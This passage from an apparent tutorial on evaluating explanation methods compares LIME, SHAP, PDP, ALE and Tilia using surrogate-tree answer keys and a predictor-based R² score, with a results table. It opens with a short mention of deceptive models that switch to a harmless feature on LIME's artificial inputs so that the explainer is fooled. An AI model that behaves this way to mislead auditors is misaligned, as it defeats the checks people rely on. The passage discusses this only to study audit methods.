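The test of AXE used deceptive models that switched to a harmless feature on LIME's artificial inputs. A surrogate tree fitted to those inputs would split on the harmless feature, and LIME would name the same feature, so LIME would wrongly get a perfect score. New inputs generated the same way would reproduce the error. The researcher would need inputs from another source, preferably including real cases that neither the tree nor the explainer has seen.

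The form of the surrogate can also favor one explainer over another. Velmurugan and colleagues found that LIME did best on linear regressions and attribute this partly to LIME's surrogate being linear. For the same reason, a tree-based explainer such as Tilia should have an advantage against a surrogate tree, even if a linear model would describe the network better. In the extreme case, where the answer key is the tree that Tilia built, no explainer could score higher than Tilia. A researcher comparing LIME and Tilia could fit both a tree and a sparse linear model as references and check whether the ranking stays the same. If it changes, the test has probably measured how closely each explainer's surrogate resembles the reference.

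### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

A recent proposal avoids the feature list altogether. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that if an explanation really describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature and add up the curves:

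$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

Here $c_j(x_j)$ is the effect the explanation assigns to feature $j$ at value $x_j$, and $\alpha_0$ sets the average. The score is the $R^2$ between $g$ and the opaque model's outputs on unseen cases. Nothing else is fitted, so a flexible learner can't make up for a bad explanation.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) proposed a forerunner of this idea in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, where they evaluated explanations "as if they were models". They measured both agreement with the network and accuracy on the true labels, though only agreement bears on faithfulness. The two measures could rank explanations differently. On data about pneumonia patients, curves built from SHAP were the most accurate of five kinds on the true labels but among the worst at reproducing the network.

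Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods on 13 real datasets and four kinds of opaque model. Besides LIME and SHAP, whose scores they averaged within 20 ranges of each feature to obtain curves, they included two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average output as one feature changes and the others keep their values from the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up small changes in output between neighbouring values. These are the average $R^2$ scores:

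| Source of the curves | As given | Values shuffled within each curve | Curves rescaled to fit the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |
| No explanation | | | 0.781 |

Shuffling makes the scores much worse, so they depend on what the curves contain. LIME improves greatly with rescaling, which suggests that the effects it estimates have roughly the right shape but the wrong size.

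The last row is a control that uses the model's average output within each range of each feature, with no explainer. It scores higher than LIME and only 0.042 lower than SHAP, so much of a high score reflects how easy the model's outputs are to predict from single features. Selbæk and Hammer state that the control scores lower than every explanation method, but they compared it only with SHAP, ALE and PDP.

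SHAP's lead over PDP also depends on the data. When the features are independent, PDP's curves are provably the best additive description, and SHAP scored slightly lower than PDP on all five artificial datasets with independent features.

The score detected damaged explanations well. Selbæk and Hammer degraded explanations by known amounts and checked whether each metric gave the original a better score. Their metric did so 96.7% of the time, close to Faithfulness Correlation's 98.0%. Infidelity gave the shuffled explanation a better score in about two-thirds of cases.

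But the score still measures agreement in output, so, like a surrogate tree, it can give a high score to an explanation that names the wrong feature. For the network that uses x2, an explanation that credits x1 instead would score about 0.92 when the two records match for 98% of borrowers, and 1 when they match for all of them. A correct explanation can also score badly. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each holds half the time. Its average output is 0.5 whatever the value of either feature, so both curves are flat and $R^2$ is 0, even for an explainer that names both features. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their method can't reward an explanation for describing interactions. They suggest comparing each score with the maximum that additive curves could achieve, but their formula for that maximum assumes independent features. On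 the real data, 48% of the scores for methods other than PDP exceeded the calculated maximum.

For LIME and SHAP, the score is also based on averages within ranges rather than on the explanation that an applicant receives. These averages combine people who have the same income but different reasons for their results. A refused applicant's explanation could therefore be wrong even when the income curve, averaged over everybody, is accurate.
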